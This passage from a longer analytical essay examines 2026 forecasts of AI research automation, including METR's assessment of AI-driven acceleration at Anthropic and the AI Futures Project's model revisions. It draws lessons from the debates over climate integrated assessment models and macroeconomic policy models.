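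| Spring 2026 | AC more than a year earlier | New time-horizon data and revised inputs |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New ways to set the AC requirement |
| November 2026 | SAR expected in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The December change came mostly from the new equations and had little to do with events. Kokotajlo noticed that the result clashed with his sense that AC could not be more than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

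In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had switched to a newer version of METR's tests and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. New measurements of AI prompted part of the change, which is closer to how intermediate predictions are supposed to help. In August, Kokotajlo still gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

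### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this estimate. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast over the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including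 models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders can't check this guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

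### Keeping only the runs that fit

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expressed the finding in its model's terms as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). Even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the August update, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

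They then conditioned the model on the new figure. Each run of the model draws its own set of parameters and simulates progress month by month. They kept only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched the estimate, without changing the equations or the parameter ranges. The median date for SAR among these runs was February 2027. In the typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation soon led to SAR.

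Requiring the runs to match a second figure, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, made the dates later. More evidence of acceleration might seem to call for earlier dates, but what matters is how steeply a run was rising, as an invented pair of runs shows:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in May 2026 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Speed-up in November 2026 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Doubling time of the excess over one | 1.6 months | 3.3 months |
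| Further time to a tenfold speed-up | 6 months | 12 months |

Both runs match the November figure, but only run B matches the May figure. Many of the runs that matched only the November figure had been rising more like run A, so removing them slowed the forecast.

Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
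| Gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expected SAR in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The simpler methods offer some support, but they rely heavily on evidence about the same company, including its employees' self-reports.

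Keeping only the runs near 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as certain, which METR did not. METR considered a total acceleration of 1.3-fold possible, and if 80% of that came from AI, AI's part would be about 1.2-fold. The original model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 at 4%. If METR's finding was five times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one, Bayes' rule raises that chance only to 17%. If the finding was twenty times as likely, the chance rises to 45%.

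### How good are the uplift data?

A speed-up in overall progress has to be much smaller than the speed-up in researchers' labour that produces it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to the speed-up in labour it would require. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling it through algorithms alone means improving them about two and a half to three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Anthropic had also been using up easy ideas faster for months, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

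Anthropic employees had reported a speed-up of about twelvefold in October, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But they did so in informal polls, answered with emoji reactions in the company's chat system, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests even a sevenfold speed-up by asking what it would be worth. Using the formula that gives research labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute one of 0.45:

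7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 ≈ 1

A company whose researchers worked seven times faster could therefore lose 91% of its computing power for experiments and still progress at its old rate. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept that trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier AI, and the median answer was 30%. By the same formula, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. However, the alternative was going back to GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than working without AI, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

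Estimates made by different methods are far apart:

| Date and source | Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, METR trial | Time developers needed for a task with AI | 19% longer |
| Spring 2026, Anthropic staff survey | Self-reported gain in output | 4 times |
| April 2026, Greenblatt | Speed-up of research labour at Anthropic | 1.55 times |
| July 2026, Kwa | Researcher uplift from coding agents at Anthropic | 2.5 times |
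| October 2026, Anthropic staff polls | Self-reported speed-up | 12 times |

In the trial, which METR (2026) describes in a later update, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down. METR thinks AI probably does speed developers up now, but a follow-up gave only weak evidence of how much because the participants were no longer representative. A May review by METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt nevertheless considers this kind of uplift among the most relevant things to track.

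People can also overestimate by counting work they would never have done without AI, such as Fradkin's podcast transcripts. METR (2026) therefore asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed about the value of their work as well as its speed.

Kwa (2026) avoided self-reports by starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times the level of 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else got faster, then:

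researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer barely depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers will have moved their time elsewhere, so eight times the code implies a larger speed-up per hour of coding. If it replaces other work well, they will have spent more time coding, so the implied speed-up per hour is smaller. This difference nearly cancels the direct effect of substitutability on the answer. The estimate's main weakness is its reliance on the amount of code. In METR's early trial, AI assistance made code for comparable tasks between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long. Correcting for the extra length, and for AI helping less with important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about two.

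Kwa's central figure of 2.5 implies that software research at Anthropic was moving about 1.7 times as fast in July. Lifland and colleagues used the same number, but for overall progress, including larger training runs. Under Cotra's assumptions, Kwa's figure implies that overall progress was only 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast, so the two estimates do not agree.

### Learning or patching?

November's revision arguably counts as learning because the model had assigned a probability to the result in advance. Without that figure, its makers could have told themselves that they had more or less expected the acceleration. They also published the mismatch within days and looked for its cause. An event with a probability of 4% doesn't refute a model by itself, since a good forecaster who gives 25 events that probability should expect about one of them to happen. But this miss matters more than missing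 a benchmark score, because the model is mainly about AI's effect on the speed of research.

The developers did less well the previous December, when they moved their dates later largely by reducing the effect of AI assistance before full coding automation. If METR is right, that change was in the wrong direction. The new speed-up was five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. The developers were still right to correct the old model's bug, although the better-built model left its users less prepared.

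The surprise also doesn't show what went wrong. Kokotajlo had entered a coding uplift of two in August, while Cotra's calculation needs a labour uplift of about ten in November. The August input may have been too low, the equations may understate how much progress uplift produces, or METR may have given AI too much credit. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both parameters and equations but reached no firm conclusions. Filtering can't settle the question because it only selects among runs of the existing equations, and it doesn't reject those equations as long as a few runs out of thousands match.

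Some people hadn't needed the model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, although Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July. The August update, published a month later, hardly changed its dates. Even without a simulation, a written prediction can show someone that they were wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra describes abandoning a forecast for the end of 2026 after seeing what AI agents had done by February.

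Mowshowitz also thought some people were now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

### What would count against the structure

Only an observation that the surviving runs can't easily fit would refute the model. Their median date for SAR is February 2027, so most of them will be wrong if Anthropic's progress is still only about twice its historical rate in the summer of 2027. The developers could then filter again and keep the slower runs, so this test can refute the model only if they decide beforehand which result would make them rewrite the equations.

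Identifying the cause of the acceleration would provide an earlier test. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of it, but Tadepalli points out that METR did not rule out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of that compute. According to Tadepalli, twice the usual amount would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold with no change in AI's help. The labour uplift implied by OpenAI's survey would multiply this by about 1.1, giving nearly 1.4, which is slightly below METR's confidence interval but close to its estimate for all developers combined. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute since 2025 would show how much of the 80% is left for AI labour to explain.

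In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph of Anthropic's scores and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits well. In the spring, Epoch AI had found an acceleration in three of four measures across the industry and linked it to reasoning models. A one-time gain from a new training method should fade, while a feedback loop should keep strengthening, so several more models from Anthropic would help distinguish the two explanations.

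Google DeepMind's recovery in late 2026 is some evidence against the feedback explanation. Tadepalli argues that if stronger internal models gave companies a decisive advantage in research, a company with weaker ones should not have caught up in public releases. Google DeepMind's internal models may still be behind, though.

The surviving runs also imply that AI matched a median researcher's research taste by September, which can be tested now. In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Judging which open-ended project is worth six months of work could be much harder.

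None of these tests covers the model's last step. As Tadepalli notes, METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, which provides little evidence about whether an AI that excels there will soon excel at everything else. Someone who expects a shortage of data from other professions to delay that step had no reason to change their mind in November.

### Grading the scenario's pace

The AI Futures Project also uses a much simpler check, comparing how far each measure has moved with how far the *AI 2027* scenario said it would move by that date. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. Later data raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August it was 70–90%.

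To get a date, they stretch the calendar:

real months = months in the scenario / pace

The scenario was published in April 2025 and has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition happens 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which would delay the transition, and AI's help with research to speed it up.

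Anyone can follow this calculation, and it requires no theory of why progress speeds up, but the result depends on what is averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo's preferred averages over categories of prediction gave 58–66% in February, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. A single scenario also has no spread of outcomes, so checking events against it can show that they are running late, but not whether the delay is cause for concern.

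The average also hid the measure that mattered most in November, AI's speed-up of research. It showed fairly steady progress, slightly slower than the scenario. The authors estimated that early in 2026 the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. By November, on their reading of METR, it was five months ahead of the scenario.

The simple method nevertheless gave earlier dates than the elaborate one. In August, a pace of 75% implied an automated coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo cited this as further evidence and moved his forecast one month earlier because of it.

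## What climate economics shows about models that mislead

The AI Futures Project revised its dates four times in a year, partly because new measurements kept arriving. Economists who model climate change may wait a century to learn whether they were right, yet US agencies have used their results to judge regulations since 2008. Those results come from integrated assessment models, which link a physical process to an economy. The long debate over these models is relevant to AI because takeoff models have a similar weakness. They also depend on a function that nobody has observed over most of its range.

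### How DICE puts a price on carbon

The best known of these models is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel memorial prize in 2018, developed it around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version. It works in five-year steps, and each calculation feeds the next:

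1. Workers, machines and buildings produce the world's output.
2. Production emits carbon dioxide, at first about 0.29 tonnes for every $1,000 of output. Climate policy can cut a share of these emissions at a cost.
3. Part of the gas stays in the atmosphere and traps heat. Doubling its concentration eventually warms the planet by 3°C.
4. Warming destroys a share of output.

The last step is the damage function. An earlier and fuller draft, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), gives its coefficient:

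share of output lost = 0.003467 × (warming in °C)²

Warming of 3°C therefore reduces output by 3.1%, and warming of 6°C reduces it by 12.5%. Barrage and Nordhaus got the 3.1% by adding estimates from a survey of published studies (1.6%), a study of climate tipping points (1%) and their own judgement of what those studies left out (0.5%).

The social cost of carbon is the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In effect, a modeller runs the model twice, the second time with an extra tonne in one year, and adds up the consumption that people lose as a result. Most of the loss comes decades later, so the modeller needs a discount rate to convert it into today's money:

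discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is how much less society values well-being simply because it comes later, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

In *Climate Change Policy*, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2013) uses this formula to explain much of the disagreement between William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives a discount rate of 5.5% if consumption grows by 2% a year. Stern argued on ethical grounds for a δ close to zero and set η at 1, which gives 2%. Damage of $1,000 a hundred years from now is worth less than $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138 at Stern's. Nordhaus's results implied a social cost of about $20 a tonne or less, and Stern's implied more than $200. They also disagreed about damages and the cost of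 cutting emissions, and Pindyck points out that each would have reached roughly the other's answer with the other's inputs.

### How far the official figure moves

The US government's interim estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $51. In late 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an estimate of $190. Suppose a rule would prevent a million tonnes of emissions at a cost of $100 million. Its benefits would be worth $51 million under the first estimate and $190 million under the second, so the choice of estimate determines whether the rule is worth its cost. E&E News' *4 things to know about EPA's new climate damage metric* attributes part of the increase to a cut in the central discount rate from 3% to 2%.

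This table compares results from DICE with those the EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives for three discount rates. The EPA's rates are starting values that change over time.

| Discount rate | DICE, 2019 dollars | EPA, 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32 | – |
| 4% | $49 | – |
| 3% | $87 | – |
| 2.5% | – | $120 |
| 2% | $176 | $190 |
| 1.5% | – | $340 |
| 1% | $485 | – |

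Lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% almost triples the EPA's estimate of the social cost of carbon. No measurement can settle which rate is right, because the choice depends partly on how much people today think they owe to future generations.

The social cost of carbon also depends on the damage estimate. Barrage and Nordhaus tried a damage function three times as large as their own, based on a review by other economists, and the social cost under their optimal policy rose from $50 to $124. The EPA ran three damage models, which gave $190, $190 and $200 at a 2% discount rate. For a tonne emitted in 2030, two of the models gave similar totals of $233 and $219, but the first put the harm to agriculture at $4 and the second at $103. The first also had a larger estimate for deaths and included $47 for lost labour productivity, which the second leaves out. The two agriculture estimates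 can't both be right, and the totals are close partly because the differences happen to cancel.

Even with the discount rate fixed at 2%, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, a 2022 study whose model was one of three the EPA used, gives a 90% range of $44 to $413, with a mean of $185. That range covers only the damage included in the model. The EPA acknowledges that its own estimates omit extreme weather, ocean acidification and most effects of changing rainfall, and so in effect value them at zero.

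Governments can also change the figure without new evidence about the climate. After a 2017 executive order, the EPA tried to count only climate impacts within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $1.15 today.

### Pindyck's charge

Pindyck concluded that we learn "very little" about climate policy from integrated assessment models. He objects that the models make a guess look like knowledge, and that a modeller who is free to choose the inputs can get almost any result. He doesn't blame modellers for being uncertain.

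His main target is the damage function. Economic theory doesn't determine its shape, and the available data cover small changes in temperature over short periods. Modellers therefore pick a curve that gives modest losses for 2 to 4°C of warming, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus had supported his choice by citing the IPCC, which put the loss from 4°C at 1–5% of GDP. The IPCC had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models.

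A curve chosen this way provides little information about damage from greater warming. Suppose one modeller makes damage rise with the square of warming and another with the fourth power, and both set the loss at 3.1% for 3°C. At 2°C their estimates differ by less than a percentage point. At 6°C the first curve gives a loss of about 12% and the second about 50%.

Pindyck also doubts DICE's assumption that warming lowers only the level of output. He cites a study of 136 countries in which higher temperatures slowed growth. Slower growth compounds, so if warming reduced annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, output after a hundred years would be about 9% lower, and the gap would keep widening.

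Nordhaus accepts some of this. He and Barrage put a "warning label" on the damage equation, which they calibrated for warming of up to 4°C. But in the 2023 draft, warming under current policies reaches 3.8°C by 2100 and 5.4°C by 2150. If the world stays on that path, a lower discount rate gives more weight to the years in which the equation no longer applies.

Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes Pindyck rejecting the usual remedy, a Monte Carlo analysis, because economists don't know the right probability distributions for the parameters or even the right equations. He would rather vary a few key parameters and show the results. Saltelli and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, varying everything at once. Both have a point, since varying only a few parameters can miss interactions between inputs, while a large simulation can obscure how little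 anyone knows about the equations.

### When the tail decides the answer

Pindyck's other complaint is that the models ignore catastrophe, which he considers the main reason to act. Part of the danger comes from the way warming feeds on itself. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more heat. If f is the combined strength of such feedbacks, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is:

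warming = warming without feedbacks / (1 − f)

Without feedbacks, doubling atmospheric CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. If the feedback factor f is 0.6, warming is 3°C. If the true value is 0.4, warming is 2°C, but if it is 0.8, warming is 6°C. Underestimating f by 0.2 therefore causes three times as large an error in predicted warming as overestimating it by 0.2, so even modest uncertainty about f leaves a long tail of extreme outcomes.

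Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, took this further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He shows that uncertainty about a model's structure makes the tails of its results fatter, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. More data don't fully remove the effect, because past experience contains so few extremes. He concludes that the effect can easily matter more than the discount rate.

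Suppose, for example, there is a 99% chance that climate change reduces people's consumption by 3% and a 1% chance that it reduces it by 90%. Measured in money, the second outcome accounts for less than a quarter of the expected loss. But a dollar matters more to people who have lost almost everything. With η at 2, the second outcome accounts for three-quarters of the expected loss of well-being. A modeller who left it out could estimate the effect of the 3% loss precisely and still miss most of the expected harm.

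Weitzman's dismal theorem is the most extreme version of the argument. In it, the expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Nordhaus replied that the theorem requires strong aversion to risk as well as fat tails. Pindyck, who shares Weitzman's concern about catastrophe, agrees that a fat tail doesn't by itself justify drastic emissions cuts. But even if the theorem holds only under limited conditions, an outcome with a probability of 1% can dominate the result, and nobody can tell from a model like DICE whether the right figure is 1% or 0.1%.

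As an alternative, Pindyck proposes asking economists and climate scientists for plausible probabilities of a few catastrophes, then estimating what averting them would be worth. He compares this to Cold War analysts' estimates of the risk of nuclear war, which helped governments assess arms control agreements. The climate figures would also be guesses, but few readers would mistake them for anything else.

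### The case for an explicit number

Defenders of the models reply that regulators need some number, and that leaving it out amounts to choosing zero. A court made the same point in 2008 when it sent back a fuel economy standard that the Department of Transportation had set without assigning any value to lower carbon emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied but said the value was "certainly not zero".

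The economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, and John Weyant of the Energy Modeling Forum, have defended integrated assessment models along these lines. Critics also have much more to correct in an explicit estimate than in a figure that an official simply declares. The US National Academies reviewed the government's method in 2017 and recommended separate modules for the economy, the climate, damages and discounting, each based on current research. The EPA followed that design in 2023.

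Pindyck accepts part of the argument. He mentions a proposal to start with a carbon tax at the official estimate of the time, $21 or $33 a tonne, and adjust it as people learn more. The tax would establish that emissions have a cost, even if nobody knows how large it is. He also considers climate policy worth paying for as insurance.

The defence shows that a rough number is better than none, but not that the number is accurate. The official estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $21 in 2010 and had risen about ninefold by 2023, before adjusting for inflation. An agency that treated $21 as accurate would have rejected rules that the 2023 figure easily justified.

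Barrage and Nordhaus also defend simplicity. They argue that a model doesn't have to copy the world, and that a small one can show the trade-off between consumption now and later more clearly than a large one. The 1992 version of DICE projected 1.17°C of warming by 2015, close to the current version's figure of 1.15°C. But it projected world output of $42 trillion for that year, compared with $118 trillion in the current version. A change in how economists compare currencies explains much of that gap, but Barrage and Nordhaus still call the history of the output projections "a complete disaster".

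### Two ways out of model-land

The success with temperature also calls for caution. The 1992 version overestimated 2015 emissions by about 16% but got the concentration of carbon dioxide almost exactly right, so at least two errors probably cancelled. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued more generally in *Science* in 1994 that agreement with data can support a model of an open system, such as the climate or an aquifer, but that nobody can verify that such a model is true. Their reasons were that outside influences are never fully known and that different models can match the same observations.

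Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, ask what a decision-maker should do about misleading models. Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which the model is perfect. People enter it when they run a simulation 10,000 times, find that something happens in 3,000 of the runs, and report a 30% chance that it will happen in reality. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem, because there are infinitely many possible sets of equations and the few that researchers have built are not a random sample of them. In some systems, a slightly wrong equation eventually leads to very wrong probabilities.

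The best way to avoid being misled by a model is to test it repeatedly on events its makers haven't seen. Thompson and Smith call tasks that allow this "weather-like". A weather forecaster can check predictions against what happens each day, and so learn how many days ahead the forecasts are worth using. In 2018 Smith and Thompson worked with a network of aid charities and showed that forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, which gave the charities time to act. They expect forecasts of some other hazards to contain almost no information, and they think knowing this will help too, because the charities can then decide on other grounds.

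In "climate-like" tasks, the model has to extrapolate, and people must make the decision before they can check the model's results. The only solution is for experts to judge how far to trust the model. An IPCC report did this for the temperature in 2100. The climate models gave a range containing 90% of their results, but the report estimated only about a two-thirds chance that the real temperature would fall inside it. This raised the chance of a temperature outside the range from 10% to about 33%, a larger change than most refinements of the models could make. *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* (Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, 2016) argues that people planning for local effects, who often take model results at face value, need the same kind of judgement.

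Expert judgement has a weakness, since the experts are often the people who built the models. But taking the 90% figure at face value is also a judgement, because it assumes the equations are perfect.

### What a model rules out

A model can also influence which policies people think are possible. Barrage and Nordhaus report that limiting warming to 1.5°C is infeasible in DICE, partly because of two limits they built into the model. The share of emissions that policy eliminates can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years, and it can't exceed 100% until after 2120, which rules out net removal of carbon dioxide from the air this century. They based these limits on runs of more detailed models with extremely high carbon prices.

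Without the limits, the model met the target in a test run for the 2023 draft. This required a carbon price of $400 a tonne by 2040 and cost almost $1 quadrillion in present value. Many other integrated assessment models have met similar targets by assuming that people will remove billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, using methods that nobody has tried at that scale. An assumption about technology that few readers of the results will see can therefore make the same target look impossible in one model and affordable in another.

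Barrage and Nordhaus are probably right that limiting warming to 1.5°C is infeasible, since they calculate that emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. But they reached that conclusion by judging what politics and engineering allow, and then wrote that judgement into the model.

### The damage function in takeoff models

In a takeoff model, the function that turns effective compute into a share of tasks automated corresponds to the damage function in a climate model. It links a quantity modellers can measure to an outcome people care about, and the evidence covers only its lower end. GATE uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale and Kwa's model uses an S-shaped curve, but neither shape comes from a theory of what makes a task hard to automate.

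The consequences resemble those of choosing between the square and the fourth power of temperature. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks today and 32.5% after a tenfold increase in effective compute. All three of these curves fit both observations:

| Growth in effective compute | Straight line | S-curve rising to 100% | S-curve levelling off at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 times | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
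| 100 times | 55% | 68% | 53% |
| 10,000 times | 100% | 97.5% | 60% |
| Minimum boost to output at that point | Unlimited | 40 times | 2.5 times |

The last row uses Davidson's lower limit, 1 / (1 − *x*), which leaves out the need for equipment. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the first and third curves are still only two or three percentage points apart, even though one leads to full automation and the other stops well short of it. That gap is probably too small for any current measure of automation to detect.

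Takeoff models rest on weaker evidence than DICE does. Climate scientists derive warming from physics that they can test in other ways, and their old temperature projections have matched observations well once corrected for actual emissions. Projections of effective compute have no comparable support, because they depend on a trend in algorithmic progress that researchers still can't agree how to measure.

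An error in the automation function also affects more of the model than an error in the damage function does. In DICE, doubling the damage from 3°C of warming takes about another 3% off output, which barely changes emissions or temperature, so a reader who distrusts the damage function can still use the temperature projection. In Davidson's model and in GATE, automation increases investment in compute and speeds up research, so an error in the automation function spreads to the rest of the model within a few years.

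AI takeoff models can be tested sooner than models of climate damage. Nobody can observe the damage from 3°C of warming for decades, but the AI Futures Project could compare METR's estimate for Anthropic with what its own model had implied three months earlier. Forecasts of time horizons, coding uplift and spending on compute can increasingly be checked soon after they are made, like weather forecasts, though predictions of when full automation will arrive remain as hard to check as long-range climate projections. So far this advantage is mostly potential, because the project has often changed its model between tests.

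Until more results accumulate, forecasters have to rely on the second option, which is to widen their models' ranges. The IPCC's correction is a rough guide to how much. In Davidson's simulation, the middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years to go from 20% to 100% automation. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a correction as large as the IPCC's would widen that range to between four months and 34 years. The IPCC was correcting models built on tested physics, so takeoff modellers have reason to widen their ranges further.

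## What macroeconomics shows about models used for policy

Widening a model's range allows for mistakes in its equations, but it doesn't help if the policy under study changes the relationships those equations describe. Economists encountered this problem in the 1970s, when governments were using large statistical models to choose taxes and interest rates. Central banks still rely on models developed from those, and the Bank of England has spent the past two years changing how it uses them.

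### The Lucas critique

Older macroeconomic models used equations for spending, investment, wages and prices. Economists estimated the equations from past data, then simulated a policy by changing one input and keeping the equations the same. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations provide "no useful information" about what a policy would do. People decide how much to spend or invest partly based on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations and therefore the equations that describe their behavior.

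One of his examples is an investment tax credit, a discount that the government gives firms for buying equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas assumed that capital costs a firm 14% a year and that a machine loses 15% of its value in that time. Ignoring other taxes, the cost of using the machine for a year is:

yearly cost = price paid × 1.14 − value of the machine a year later

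The second term depends on what people expect the government to do next. If they expect the credit to end soon, a used machine is worth more than if they expect it to be permanent, because new machines will go back to costing $100 instead of staying at $90.

| What firms face and expect | Price paid | Value a year later | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, now or later | $100 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
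| A permanent credit | $90 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| No credit now, a one-in-five chance of one next year | $100 | $83.30 | $30.70 |
| A credit now, none next year | $90 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

An economist who treats every credit as permanent will predict investment as if the credit lowered the cost by $2.90. But governments use these credits to fight recessions, so firms expect them to come and go. If a credit lasts a year and returns after five years on average, switching it on lowers the cost by $13.10. In Lucas's model investment responds in proportion to the fall in cost, so the economist's prediction is too small by a factor of 4.5. If the credit came and went every other year, the factor would be about seven.

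His better-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. A shopkeeper who can charge more can't tell at once whether people want more of her goods or whether all prices are rising. She produces more to the extent that she believes the former. Across the economy this gives:

output above normal = β × θ × (inflation − expected inflation)

β is how readily people shift work and sales from later to now. θ is the share of unexpected price changes that are specific to one product. While average inflation stays at 2%, output is high whenever inflation is, and an economist will find what looks like a stable trade-off. If the government then holds inflation at 6% to raise output, people come to expect 6% and the gain disappears. Erratic inflation also lowers θ. If general and product-specific price changes vary equally, θ is a half, and tripling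 the variance of the general ones cuts it to a quarter.

Lucas expected β to be fairly stable because it depends on tastes and technology, whereas expected inflation and θ depend on policy. He also argued that accurate forecasts do not show that a model is fit for choosing policy. Forecasters of the time adjusted their equations after each run of errors, which kept their forecasts close to events for a few quarters but did not tell them what a new policy would do. The AI Futures Project's repeated revisions could have the same effect.

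Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which a fixed trade-off between them would not allow. But Keynesian economists who tested for changes in behaviour attributed this mostly to other causes. Lucas showed that policy can change a model's parameters, though the size of the change in a given case has to be measured.

### Assumptions nobody believes

Christopher Sims (1980) criticized the same models over identification, the assumptions that let an economist tell cause from effect. If the price and sales of coffee both change, the reason could be supply or demand. Economists separate the two by finding something that affects only one. Even bad weather in Brazil affects both, because buyers who hear about it will stockpile coffee, as Christiano explains in an account of Sims's work.

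Large models contained many such assumptions, and Sims wrote that their claims to identification "cannot be taken seriously". He still thought the models were useful for forecasting and policy analysis. As an alternative, he proposed vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables, with few assumptions about what causes what.

The estimates behind takeoff models have the same weakness. Whitfill and Wu inferred how easily compute replaces researchers from how AI companies responded to wages and chip prices. That works if wages change for reasons outside the companies' control, but the companies themselves bid up researchers' pay. Estimates of the returns to research effort have a similar problem. Companies hire more researchers when progress looks promising, so part of the correlation between effort and progress may come from progress increasing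 effort.

### The models that replaced them

Economists answered Lucas by building models out of people's decisions. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model follows households and firms that plan ahead, random shocks that upset their plans, and markets that all affect one another. A minimal version has three equations:

output gap = next period's expected gap − *s* × (interest rate − expected inflation − neutral rate)

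inflation = *b* × expected inflation + *k* × output gap

interest rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is how far output is above or below its normal level, and the neutral rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The third equation is the central bank's rule. If the bank changes it, the model recalculates the expectations in the other two equations. This meets Lucas's objection only if *s*, *b* and *k* stay the same when the rule changes.

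Before 2008, most macroeconomic models used for policy had no banks that could fail. In November 2007, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who combined models with judgement and other methods, expected the US economy to grow by 2.6% over 2008, but it shrank by 3.3%. Volker Wieland and Maik Wolters later ran six models on the data available before each of five recessions. On average, the models were about as accurate as professional forecasters, but neither the models nor the forecasters predicted the collapse of late 2008.

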